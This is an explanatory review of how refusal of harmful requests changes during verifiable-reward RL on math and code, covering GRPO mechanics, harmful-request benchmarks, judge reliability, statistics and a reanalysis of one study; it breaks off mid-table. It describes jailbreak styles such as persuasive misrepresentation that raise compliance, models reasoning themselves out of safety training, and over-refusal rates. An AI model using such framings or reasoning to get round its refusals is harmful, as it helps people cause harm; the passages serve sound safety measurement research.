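# How Refusal of Harmful Requests Changes During Verifiable-Reward RL on Math and Code

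## What is verifiable-reward training, and why might it change refusals?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes an answer, the program marks it right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make right answers more likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Its method kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned model of human preferences scores each answer, but replaced the preference model with a checking function.

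Developers also train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. The same set of weights produces these refusals and the model's solutions to equations. An RLVR run on algebra contains no harmful requests, but every update changes weights that refusals depend on. The model could refuse less or more often after the run, and the reward would not reflect either change. Only an experiment can show how far and how soon the harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful help) moves during such training.

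### One training step, on one problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The same model can therefore attempt a problem eight times and write eight different solutions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which depends on this variation between solutions and is now used in most RLVR work.

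Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, which is 1. The model writes eight solutions, and two give 1 as the final answer. The checker extracts the final answer from each solution, compares it with the stored one, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It doesn't check the working, so a solution that reaches 1 through bad arithmetic gets the same reward as a correct derivation.

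The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse that solution did than its siblings:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct solution gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct solutions and lowers that of every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to those numbers. To keep the update small, the algorithm compares each token's new probability with its probability when the solution was generated. Once the ratio passes a set limit, that token stops contributing to the update. The slightly changed model then writes solutions to other problems, and the cycle repeats.

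If all eight solutions are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A single correct solution among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 if four of the eight are correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Some researchers drop the division, but this puts less weight on problems that the model almost never solves.

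In this procedure, the current model generates the solutions, which makes them on-policy data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model instead imitates responses that a person or another model has already written. Several arguments for why RLVR might preserve refusals start from this difference.

Real runs repeat the step thousands of times. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained a model named R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 solutions per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million graded solutions. The reward gave equal weight to correctness and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.

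For code, the checker runs the program. Contest problems in the *DeepSeek-R1* training data came with hidden test cases for correctness and speed, and bug-fixing tasks came with unit tests that the faulty code failed. Where a contest site did not publish its tests, the developers had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. They discarded tests that known correct submissions failed, then selected tests that known faulty submissions failed. They left mathematical proofs out of the data because a program could not easily check proofs written in ordinary prose.

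### The objective, and the term that resists change

*DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, states the whole objective in one line. In slightly simplified notation, training maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a problem, y an answer that the model writes, r the 0-or-1 reward, π the model in training and π₀ a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before the run. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It takes the answers that the trained model writes and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. A model that has abandoned half of the reference's answers, by probability, and doubled the probability of the rest has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. The coefficient β sets the price: with β at 0.04 that shift costs 0.028 of reward, and with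 β at 0.001 it costs 0.0007.

This KL penalty is the only part of the objective that discourages changes unrelated to solving problems. The protection it could give refusals varies a great deal from run to run. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. The R1-Zero run also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from a recent copy and did not limit total drift over the full run. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to call tools while solving math problems, omits the penalty entirely. Where the penalty is used, it is averaged over the training problems, so a model that answers math questions much as before incurs no extra penalty if it begins to answer harmful ones.

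Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also appears often in this literature, is the older method that GRPO simplifies, and *Tulu 3* used it. PPO limits large updates in the same way as GRPO, but it estimates the expected reward with a second learned model, typically about as large as the model being trained, while GRPO uses the group average. PPO also subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, which *DeepSeek-R1* suggests may discourage long answers.

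REINFORCE++ (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also has no second model. It normalizes advantages over the whole batch of problems instead of within each group, and its basic version, like PPO, puts the KL penalty inside the reward. When Hu and colleagues trained a chat model against a learned preference reward, the KL divergence rose quickly under GRPO and stayed much smaller under REINFORCE++. This is one reason to suspect that the choice of algorithm could also affect refusals.

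### Where refusals come from

A base model has been trained only to predict text, not to refuse requests. Developers turn it into an instruct model by training it further on instructions and good responses to them, including refusals of harmful requests. Many also use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, or reinforcement learning with a reward for safe behavior.

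The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version of the SFT part. A model receives a written safety policy together with a request and writes several candidate responses, each with its reasoning. A judge model labels the responses and discards those that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Another model rewrites the reasoning in the remaining responses so that it deliberates about general safety principles instead of reciting the policy. The developers then fine-tune on the results with the policy deleted from the prompt, so that the model learns to reason this way without being shown the policy. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the dataset for that stage.

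*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such training changes OLMo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) had published the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage of their training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% after the SFT stage of the Instruct version. The other 61% of the base model's answers were not necessarily refusals, because the judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, which excludes rambling or useless answers.

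What we can learn from an RLVR run about refusals depends on the model it starts from. R1-Zero and the RL-Zero variants of OLMo 3 started from base models. If such a model complies with many harmful requests after RL, it can't be because it lost trained refusals, since it never had any. These runs can show little beyond whether RL on math creates or removes some incidental caution. Trained refusals can be lost only in a run that starts from an instruct model or another checkpoint that has had refusal training.

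Readers can easily miss whether a paper's RLVR runs started from base models or instruct models, and an unchanged harmfulness score means something different in each case. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), one of the main studies of refusal under RLVR, examined six RLVR models built on the Qwen2.5 family. Three started from base models and three from instruct models.

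### Why people began to ask

The concern predates RLVR. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that a safety-trained model becomes less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets, even when nobody intends to weaken its safety, though the damage is smaller than from harmful data. The finding concerned SFT, which left open whether reinforcement learning on equally harmless problems would have the same effect.

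The question became pressing in early 2025, when DeepSeek-AI released the weights of R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, along with smaller "distilled" models trained to imitate it. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, and the distilled R1-70B with Llama 3.3, the instruct model it was built from. The figures are safety rates, the percentage of responses that a judge found safe.

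| Model | Harmful requests from laws and company policies | Help with cyberattacks | Abuse of a code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 |
| R1-70B (distilled) | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 |

The distilled model is worse than Llama 3.3 in every column. R1 is safer than V3 on the broad set of requests but clearly less safe on the two cybersecurity tests.

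Similar reports followed. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) argued that after harmless reasoning training, models can reason themselves out of their safety training. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) included greater vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) in what they called the "RLVR tax", but acknowledged that SFT on reasoning data has similar drawbacks. Their refusal numbers, however, count factual questions that a model leaves unanswered, which fell from 480 for V3 to 81 for R1. That drop doesn't show that R1 is more willing to help with harmful requests.

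Cho and colleagues, by contrast, suggested that RLVR might be an exception to the SFT finding and improve reasoning without weakening refusals. They noted that its effect on safety was still largely unexplored.

### What released models cannot settle

None of the comparisons in the table isolates RLVR. The distilled R1-70B was not itself trained with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on about 800,000 written samples. The most consistent decline in the table is therefore another SFT result, which is also how Zhou and colleagues interpret it. The other five distilled models started from base models, so comparing one of them with the instruct model of the same size does not show the same model before and after training.

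R1 and V3 also share a base model. To make R1, the developers fine-tuned that base model on a few thousand worked examples and ran reinforcement learning (RL) on reasoning problems. They sampled solutions from the resulting model, mixed them with other material into the 800,000-sample dataset, and fine-tuned the base model again on that dataset. The first RL stage therefore affected the final model only through the sampled solutions. A second RL stage of 1,700 steps followed, and in its last 400 steps the reward included learned models of helpfulness and safety. The developers trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and the RL data included 12,000 questions about harmlessness. R1 scores 12.8 points above V3 on one test and 32.6 points below it on another, but we can't tell which parts of the training caused these differences.

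Comparing the finished OLMo 3 models does not isolate the effect of verifiable-reward training, even though all the training stages are public. The Think version, which reasons before answering, gave more unsafe answers than the Instruct version, but Latif and colleagues point out that the two differ in training data and objectives. Reasoning at answer time can also increase unsafe answers by itself. When they turned on thinking in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and changed nothing else, unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. A comparison between a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one therefore includes some of this effect as well as any effect of training.

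Comparing successive checkpoints from a single run avoids most of these problems, because the data, the reward and the starting model stay the same and only the number of training steps varies. Checkpoints also show when a behavior changed. In R1-Zero, the word "wait", a sign that the model is reconsidering, was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000, although the word was not part of the reward. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show that the word became common, but not that this happened late in training, near step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer. The same comparison for refusals could hide when they dropped, or miss a dip followed by a recovery.

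*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) is a careful example of tracking a behavior through training. It evaluated OLMo 3 Think at 16 points: after SFT, after DPO, at 13 steps of the RLVR stage from step 50 to step 1,375, and at the final release. It used the same 76 tasks, system prompt and judge at every checkpoint. It tested for the pursuit of goals that serve almost any other goal, such as acquiring resources, rather than for refusal. Few experiments have tracked refusal in this way. Most existing studies of refusal compare a model before and after training, which can show that refusals changed but not when.

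## How is harmful compliance measured along a training run?

To plot harmful compliance over training, researchers save checkpoints at chosen steps, send each one the same list of harmful requests, and use a judge model or classifier to label every response as harmful, safe or refusing. The share labeled harmful at each checkpoint gives one point on the curve. This takes little compute compared with training, since testing 15 checkpoints on 400 requests each produces 6,000 responses, while a run like R1-Zero's involves millions of graded solutions.

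Everything except the weights has to stay the same from one checkpoint to the next, including the system prompt, the sampling settings, the length limit and the judge's instructions. Otherwise a change in the setup can look like an effect of training. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 and Gemma models' rate of compliance with harmful requests was 7 to 30 percentage points higher when the prompt lacked the formatting tokens that normally mark off the user's message. Leaving out these tokens barely affected Llama 3 models.

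Temperature, which sets how often a model picks less probable tokens, mattered less in a test by Latif and colleagues. One OLMo 3 checkpoint gave unsafe answers to between 3.0% and 4.1% of SORRY-Bench requests at temperatures up to 1.0, and to 8.3% at 1.3. Results varied slightly even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Two such runs of the same checkpoint gave unsafe answers to 3.9% and 3.0% of requests, and only 63% of the responses were identical. The likely cause is rounding error that varies with how the software batches requests. It can change a single token, after which the rest of the response differs too.

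The effect can be large enough to reverse a result. Latif and colleagues twice compared VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with a copy they had trained further using GRPO and a safety reward. Both comparisons used temperature zero and the same 200 requests, but the trained copy was 3.0 points less safe in one and 5.5 points safer in the other. For their main results, they instead sampled eight responses per request and averaged over them.

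### What the prompt sets can detect

A harmful request is useful for measuring compliance only if the model could answer it. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, criticized older prompt sets for including requests that no model could fulfill, such as one for classified information about nuclear weapons. Such a request gets a safe label at every checkpoint, which makes the measured change in compliance smaller. Their set, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests in six categories. They kept only requests that the latest models from major providers refused, and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. An instruct model with good refusal training should therefore start near zero on StrongREJECT, which makes a loss of refusals easy to see but leaves almost no room for improvement.

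SORRY-Bench usually gives a higher starting rate. Its 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories, include topics such as legal advice that some developers restrict and others allow. Of the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested, 27 complied with between 20% and 50% of the requests. A curve that starts there has room to rise or fall, but the same rise could come from more legal advice or from more help with harassment. The category rates help only a little in telling these apart, since one changed response moves a category's rate by ten percentage points.

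AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a public set of 1,200 prompts on 12 hazards, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, privacy and specialized advice. It is the largest set Latif and colleagues used, so it can detect smaller changes in the overall rate of harmful compliance.

A model can keep refusing direct requests while becoming easier to jailbreak. *HarmBench* (2024) was designed to expose this weakness, and its first evaluation ran 18 automated attack methods against 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), some HarmBench test cases embed the harmful aim in a realistic story or personal situation, which makes jailbreaks succeed more often. WildJailbreak builds its adversarial prompts from tactics that real users tried on chatbots, and also includes harmless prompts in the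 same style.

SORRY-Bench also tests the same weakness with fewer resources, by rewriting every request in 20 styles. Persuasive framings have the largest effect. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of the requests in its worst style, a persuasion technique that relies on misrepresentation. Encoding requests, for example in Morse code, mostly lowers compliance because models can't read them. If RLVR improved a model's ability to work through a cipher, compliance on encoded requests could rise during training without any change in the model's willingness to help.

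Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has to be measured with separate prompts. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, many of which look dangerous on the surface, and 200 unsafe ones. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 worked solutions to grade-school math problems (SFT, not RL) and compared refusals before and after, using XSTest and other prompt sets. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, and refusal of harmless ones fell from 19.8% to 7.3%. The gap between the two rates narrowed only slightly, from 75.7 to 73.7 points. Most of the drop therefore looks like a general loss of reluctance rather than a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which the harmful prompts alone could not have shown.

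### From a response to a label

The simplest judge searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as compliance. This method becomes unreliable after fine-tuning, because training can change how a model words its refusals. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, a study of a distilled R1 model, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) hand-labeled 50 responses to harmful requests. Phrase matching recognized all the compliant responses but only 36% of the refusals. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, recognized 84% of the refusals. Heimann and Jacob also warn that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style.

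On a training curve, this error would look just like a real drop in refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests at every checkpoint but comes to word its refusals differently. If phrase matching recognizes 95% of those refusals at the start and only 36% at the end, the measured refusal rate falls from 85.5% to 32.4%.

Phrase matching also miscounts responses that neither refuse nor help. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses, most of them to jailbreak prompts, on a scale from 0 (no harmful help) to 1. Phrase matching scored the responses 0.484 too high on average, while the judge they built for StrongREJECT was off by 0.012. On SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues measured judges' agreement with people beyond chance, where 100% is perfect agreement. Phrase matching reached 37.3%, GPT-4o reached 78.9%, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on human labels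 reached 81.0%. The classifier released with HarmBench was nearly unbiased on the StrongREJECT responses but reached only 52.5% on SORRY-Bench, so a judge that works well on one kind of response may not work well on another.

Judges also differ in what they count. For Xie and colleagues, a response complies if it gives substantial content that directly assists the request, even after an apology or a warning. Everything else counts as refusal, including gibberish and a cheerful "Sure" with nothing useful after it. Souly and colleagues use a graded score:

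score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to a 0-to-1 range. A non-refusal rated 3 on both terms gets a score of 0.5. If training makes the model more coherent and its response to the same request is then rated 4 on both, the score rises to 0.75, even though the model refuses just as often. RLVR is meant to raise ability, so a rising StrongREJECT score is hard to interpret unless the refusal term is reported separately.

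Language-model judges are self-consistent but agree less well with each other. On the same set of responses, Latif and colleagues found that Claude Haiku marked about 23% as unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. They report that the judges rank checkpoints almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, which would make the shape of a curve of unsafe rates more trustworthy than its height. But their three example checkpoints don't fit this pattern well. One has the highest unsafe rate of the three according to Haiku (67%) and the lowest according to GPT (31%). A curve needs the same judge throughout, and having a second judge check a sample from each checkpoint would be wise.

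### Reasoning traces and missing answers

Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read its trace (the reasoning it writes out first) as well as its final answer. Latif and colleagues therefore define three ways to score a response. Under *Ans*, the judge scores only the final answer. Under *Any*, the judge scores the trace and the answer separately, and the response counts as unsafe if either one is. Under *Full*, the judge scores the whole output at once. If a model drafts a phishing email in its trace and then refuses in its answer, the response is safe under *Ans* but unsafe under *Any*.

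Full doesn't catch everything that Ans catches, even though the whole output includes the answer. Of 1,600 responses from VibeThinker-3B, 41 had a final answer labeled unsafe inside an output labeled safe. Length may be part of the problem, because in that experiment the judge received only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of any text longer than 6,000. RLVR often lengthens traces, so a limit like this could leave out more of the output as training goes on.

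The measured rate of unsafe answers can depend heavily on answer coverage, the share of responses that contain a final answer. Under temperature-zero decoding, VibeThinker-3B finished an answer for only 765 of AILuminate's 1,200 prompts (63.8%). The judge found 140 of those answers unsafe, which is 18.3% of the answers but only 11.7% of the prompts. The lower figure counts the 435 missing answers as safe. If all of them had been unsafe, the rate would have been 47.9%.

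The choice of denominator even changes whether VibeThinker-3B looks more or less safe than the model it was made from. Latif and colleagues take that model to be Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which gave unsafe answers to 15.5% of the same prompts. VibeThinker-3B's rate is either 18.3% or 11.7%, depending on the denominator.

The missing answers came from the model getting stuck in its reasoning, not from refusals. The median unfinished response was about 58,000 characters long, compared with 4,300 for finished ones, and 87% of the unfinished responses repeated some 120-character passage at least three times. On a separate test of 200 prompts, with sampling at temperature 0.6, the model answered 97.1% of the time, even with a tighter length limit.

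A training run could produce the same illusion gradually. If later checkpoints reason for longer and more of their responses hit the limit, compliance will appear to fall unless the researchers report coverage at every step. They can also exclude missing answers by comparing two checkpoints on only the requests that both answered, though those requests may be easier or less dangerous than the full set.

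### An inference setting that looks like training

Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 in this way, including the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which gave more unsafe answers with thinking turned on. The first two columns of results below show the share of final answers that their main judge classified as unsafe, on AILuminate and SORRY-Bench combined. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if thinking had no effect. The last two columns cover SORRY-Bench alone and use its own judge.

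| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | p-value | SORRY-Bench compliance, off | SORRY-Bench compliance, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | < 0.001 | 68.8% | 82.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | < 0.001 | 50.6% | 72.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | < 0.001 | 31.3% | 53.2% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | 0.0535 | 37.1% | 58.6% |

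Thinking raised the rate at all four model sizes, although the increase in the largest model just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The size of the increase differs between the two judges. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it is 1.7 points in one pair of columns and 21.5 in the other, though part of that gap may come from the different mix of prompts.

The same effect can distort a before-and-after test of a single model. Suppose a researcher tests an instruct model that answers directly, trains it with RLVR using a template that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and retests it with that template. Harmful compliance could rise by several points because of the template alone. To rule this out, the researcher has to test the starting checkpoint with the reasoning template too. The same check matters for the prompting template in Cho and colleagues' comparison. Even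 then, RLVR may teach the model to reason for longer, and longer reasoning may raise compliance. That would be a real effect of training, but different from a loss of trained refusals.

### How large a change has to be

Even with a perfect judge, the measured rate has sampling error, because any list of requests is a sample of the harmful things people might ask. Suppose a checkpoint complies with 40 of 400 requests, a rate of 10%. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 2.9 percentage points either way. At the same rate, the margin would be 3.3 points on StrongREJECT, 2.8 on SORRY-Bench and 1.7 on AILuminate.

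This formula fails for rates near zero, where a well-trained instruct model may start. If none of 400 responses is harmful, it gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never comply. In that case, the Wilson interval, which Latif and colleagues use for individual rates, runs from 0 to about 1%.

Comparing two checkpoints request by request is better than comparing their overall percentages. For example, if 12 of 400 requests flip from a safe response to a harmful one between step 0 and step 500, and 4 flip the other way, the net rise is 8 requests, or 2 points. McNemar's exact test ignores the 384 requests that didn't flip, because they don't show the direction of change. It computes the probability that 16 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4. The chance of four or fewer heads is 2,517 in 65,536, or 0.038, and doubling it to cover both directions gives a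 p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold for evidence of a change.

The same 2-point rise in compliance can be much stronger or weaker evidence of a real change, depending on how many prompts flipped in each direction. If eight prompts flip to compliance and none flip back, the p-value is 0.008, but if 40 flip to compliance and 32 flip back, it is about 0.4. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper reports only the two compliance rates.

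Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If we treated the checkpoints in the 12-to-4 example as separate samples with rates of 10% and 12%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.3 points. Using the flips reduces it to just under 2. The approximate interval for the rise is then 0.05 to 3.95 points, which barely excludes zero, even though the exact test gives a p-value of 0.08. Latif and colleagues got a similar split for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with an interval of 0.06 to 3.44 points and a p-value of 0.0535. Results this close to the significance threshold are weak evidence either for or against a rise.

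### Trends and repeated runs

Comparing each of 15 later checkpoints with the starting model takes 15 significance tests. If the rate of harmful compliance hasn't changed and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The exact figure will differ in practice because the tests share a starting checkpoint and neighboring checkpoints resemble each other. Still, the largest increase in harmful compliance along a run may well be noise.

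One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests the threshold becomes 0.0033, and even 12 flips toward compliance against 1 flip back would fall just short of significance. A slow drift could easily go undetected.

A better approach is to test the whole curve at once. For request *i* at training step *t*, a simple model is

log-odds of a harmful response = aᵢ + b · t

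where aᵢ reflects how readily the model complies with that particular request and b is the drift that all requests share. Only b needs a test, so there is one p-value instead of 15. The fit also uses the checkpoints in the middle of the run. If change follows a straight line and each of 16 equally spaced checkpoints has independent noise of size σ, the standard error of the estimated total change is about 0.81σ. Subtracting the first checkpoint from the last gives 1.41σ.

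Heimann and Jacob used a related method, the Cochran–Armitage trend test, to show that refusal rose steadily across four settings of their fine-tuning method. The standard version of that test assumes that responses are independent, which is wrong when the same requests are repeated at every checkpoint. The aᵢ terms account for this dependence. Another option is to resample whole requests at random, keeping all the responses to each one together, as Latif and colleagues did with eight responses per request. A straight line can miss a dip followed by a full recovery, because the slope may be near zero. Researchers who expect such a shape need to fit a curve, preferably one they chose before seeing the data.

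All these calculations describe a single run. A second run with a different random seed would train on the problems in a different order and sample different solutions, so it might end with a different refusal rate. Adding harmful requests to the evaluation does not reduce that uncertainty. Heimann and Jacob trained every version of their method with five seeds, and the standard deviation of harmful-request refusal between seeds ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 points. At 4.3, two runs of the same method would differ by almost 5 points on average, which is more than many of the changes an RLVR study might try to detect.

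They handled this by comparing methods within each seed. One version of their method kept an average of 4.8 points more refusal than ordinary SFT, with a gain in all five seeds (p ≈ 0.036). Latif and colleagues trained each of their safety-restoration methods only once, so their intervals leave out variation between seeds. These figures come from SFT, and the spread could be larger under RLVR, where each run also generates its own training data. For a claim about RLVR in general, five runs count as five observations, no matter how many requests and checkpoints each one includes.

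## How much does refusal change between the start and the end of training?

The broadest direct evidence comes from Cho and colleagues, who compared six RLVR models with the models they started from. On average, the six gave harmful answers slightly less often after training. The three that started from instruct models gave them slightly more often, by about 0.6, 2.3 and 4.0 percentage points. Only those three had been trained to refuse before RLVR, so only they could lose trained refusals.

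### Six models, five prompt sets, two judges

Three of the six models were already public. Two come from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applies RLVR directly to open base models, and the third is CodeR1, which was trained on programming problems. Cho and colleagues trained the other three on math, two with GRPO and one with REINFORCE++. The starting models were the base model Qwen2.5-7B, its math version Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and instruct models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

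Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts. Of these, 1,000 came from the BeaverTails dataset and covered many kinds of harm. Another 178 asked for hate speech, 40 dealt with divisive subjects such as immigration, 100 involved physical danger, and 100 were harmful questions from an older dataset.

Two judges scored the responses. The HarmBench classifier labeled each one harmful or not, which gives a harmfulness rate. A smaller model scored each one's harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful). Neither judge labeled refusals separately, so the study measures harmful compliance but not how often the models refused.

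In an analysis paired by prompt, the harmfulness rate fell by 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1), averaged over all prompts and all six models. The harmfulness score changed by −0.019 (interval −0.040 to 0.006). For two models trained with SFT, the rate rose by 24.75 points and the score by 0.828. Cho and colleagues concluded that RLVR, unlike SFT, keeps safety guardrails in place.

The one-sided significance test checked only for an increase in average harmfulness, and the p-value of 1.000 for the rate means there was no evidence of one. An individual model could still have become more harmful if others became less harmful.

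### The average depends on the starting models

The table splits the pooled result into its six runs. The BeaverTails rates are as published. The last two columns combine all five prompt sets, weighted by the number of prompts in each.

| Starting model | RLVR training | BeaverTails harmfulness rate, before | After | Change in rate, all sets (points) | Change in 0–4 score, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
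| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Math, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Math, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 | +0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Math, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 | +0.19 |

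The six changes in rate average −3.3 points, which matches the published figure up to rounding. The rate rose in four runs, by an average of 2.4 points, and fell in the two that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts before any RLVR.

Leaving out the REINFORCE++ run alone changes the sign of the average, to +0.2. The paper gives that run's starting model as Qwen2.5-Math-7B in its list of models but puts the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in its table of math scores. If the run started from the instruct model, it would show a rise of about 25 points, and the pooled result would be a rise of 4.3. The Math model is much more likely, because only that starting point reproduces the published average, and because the trained model's 66.2% on the grade-school math test GSM8K is close to the Math model's 65.6% and far from the instruct model's 91.4%.

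The published interval is narrow because it treats each of about 8,500 pairs of responses (six models on 1,418 prompts) as a separate observation. Treating each of the six runs as one observation instead gives an interval from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 7, which rules out very little.

### What a fall means in a model that never learned to refuse

Qwen2.5-Math-7B rarely refused harmful requests before training, so the steep falls in harmful responses can't show that RLVR preserves refusal. They could mean that RL on math made the model more cautious, but the size of the change depends on the judge. In the REINFORCE++ run, the rate of harmful responses measured by HarmBench fell by a third, from 59.8% to 39.4% over all five sets, while the other judge's score fell by only 0.09 on a scale of 0 to 4.

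The classifier was instructed not to count vague or very short responses as harmful, which suggests one explanation. If training made the model's answers to harmful requests shorter, vaguer or more like attempts at a math problem, the rate would drop sharply even though the model refused no more often. The paper doesn't report the number of refusals, which would settle this.

Latif and colleagues found mixed results for another base model, OLMo 3 7B, after RL on math with no other training in between. Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% to 35.1% on 440 SORRY-Bench prompts and rose from 35.4% to 39.2% on 1,200 AILuminate prompts. Neither difference is clearly larger than sampling error. Whether unsafe answers rise or fall in a base model seems to depend at least as much on the prompts and the judge as on the training.

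### The three runs that started from instruct models

It is unclear whether refusal changed in two of these runs. CodeR1's harmfulness rate barely changed, but its harmfulness score fell by 0.21, a larger change than in any other run. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on math had its rate on BeaverTails rise from 14.3% to 17.1%. If the two rates came from separate samples, the margin of error on this 2.8-point increase would be 3.2 points. A paired test might give a smaller margin.

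By contrast, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. This increase is twice the margin of error and would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 30 combinations of run and prompt set. The second judge's score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. Cho and colleagues describe the change as a marginal drift, and it is small compared with what they found for SFT, but it is a relative increase of about 59%.

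The rise also wasn't consistent across the other four sets. The rate stayed level for hate speech, fell by 2.5 points for divisive subjects and by 2 for physical danger, and rose by 2 for the older harmful questions. Those sets have between 40 and 178 prompts each, which is too few to reliably detect a rise of a few points. It's also possible that training weakened refusals only for some kinds of harm that BeaverTails covers and the others don't.

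The three runs are weak evidence of a general effect. Their changes in rate average 2.3 points, and a test that treats them as three observations gives a p-value of about 0.14. Two of the three share a starting model, and Cho and colleagues report only one result per configuration, so the variation between seeds is unknown. The largest change in the three runs is no bigger than the spread between seeds in some of Heimann and Jacob's SFT experiments.

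### How hard did these runs push the models?

A run that hardly changes a model is a poor test of whether training erodes its refusals. Cho and colleagues used early stopping, which ends a run before its planned length, and they don't report the number of steps. The penalty for drifting from the reference model was very weak, though, with a KL coefficient of 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one.

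Their two math runs from instruct models left math ability almost where it was:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.4% | 77.2% | 10.0% |
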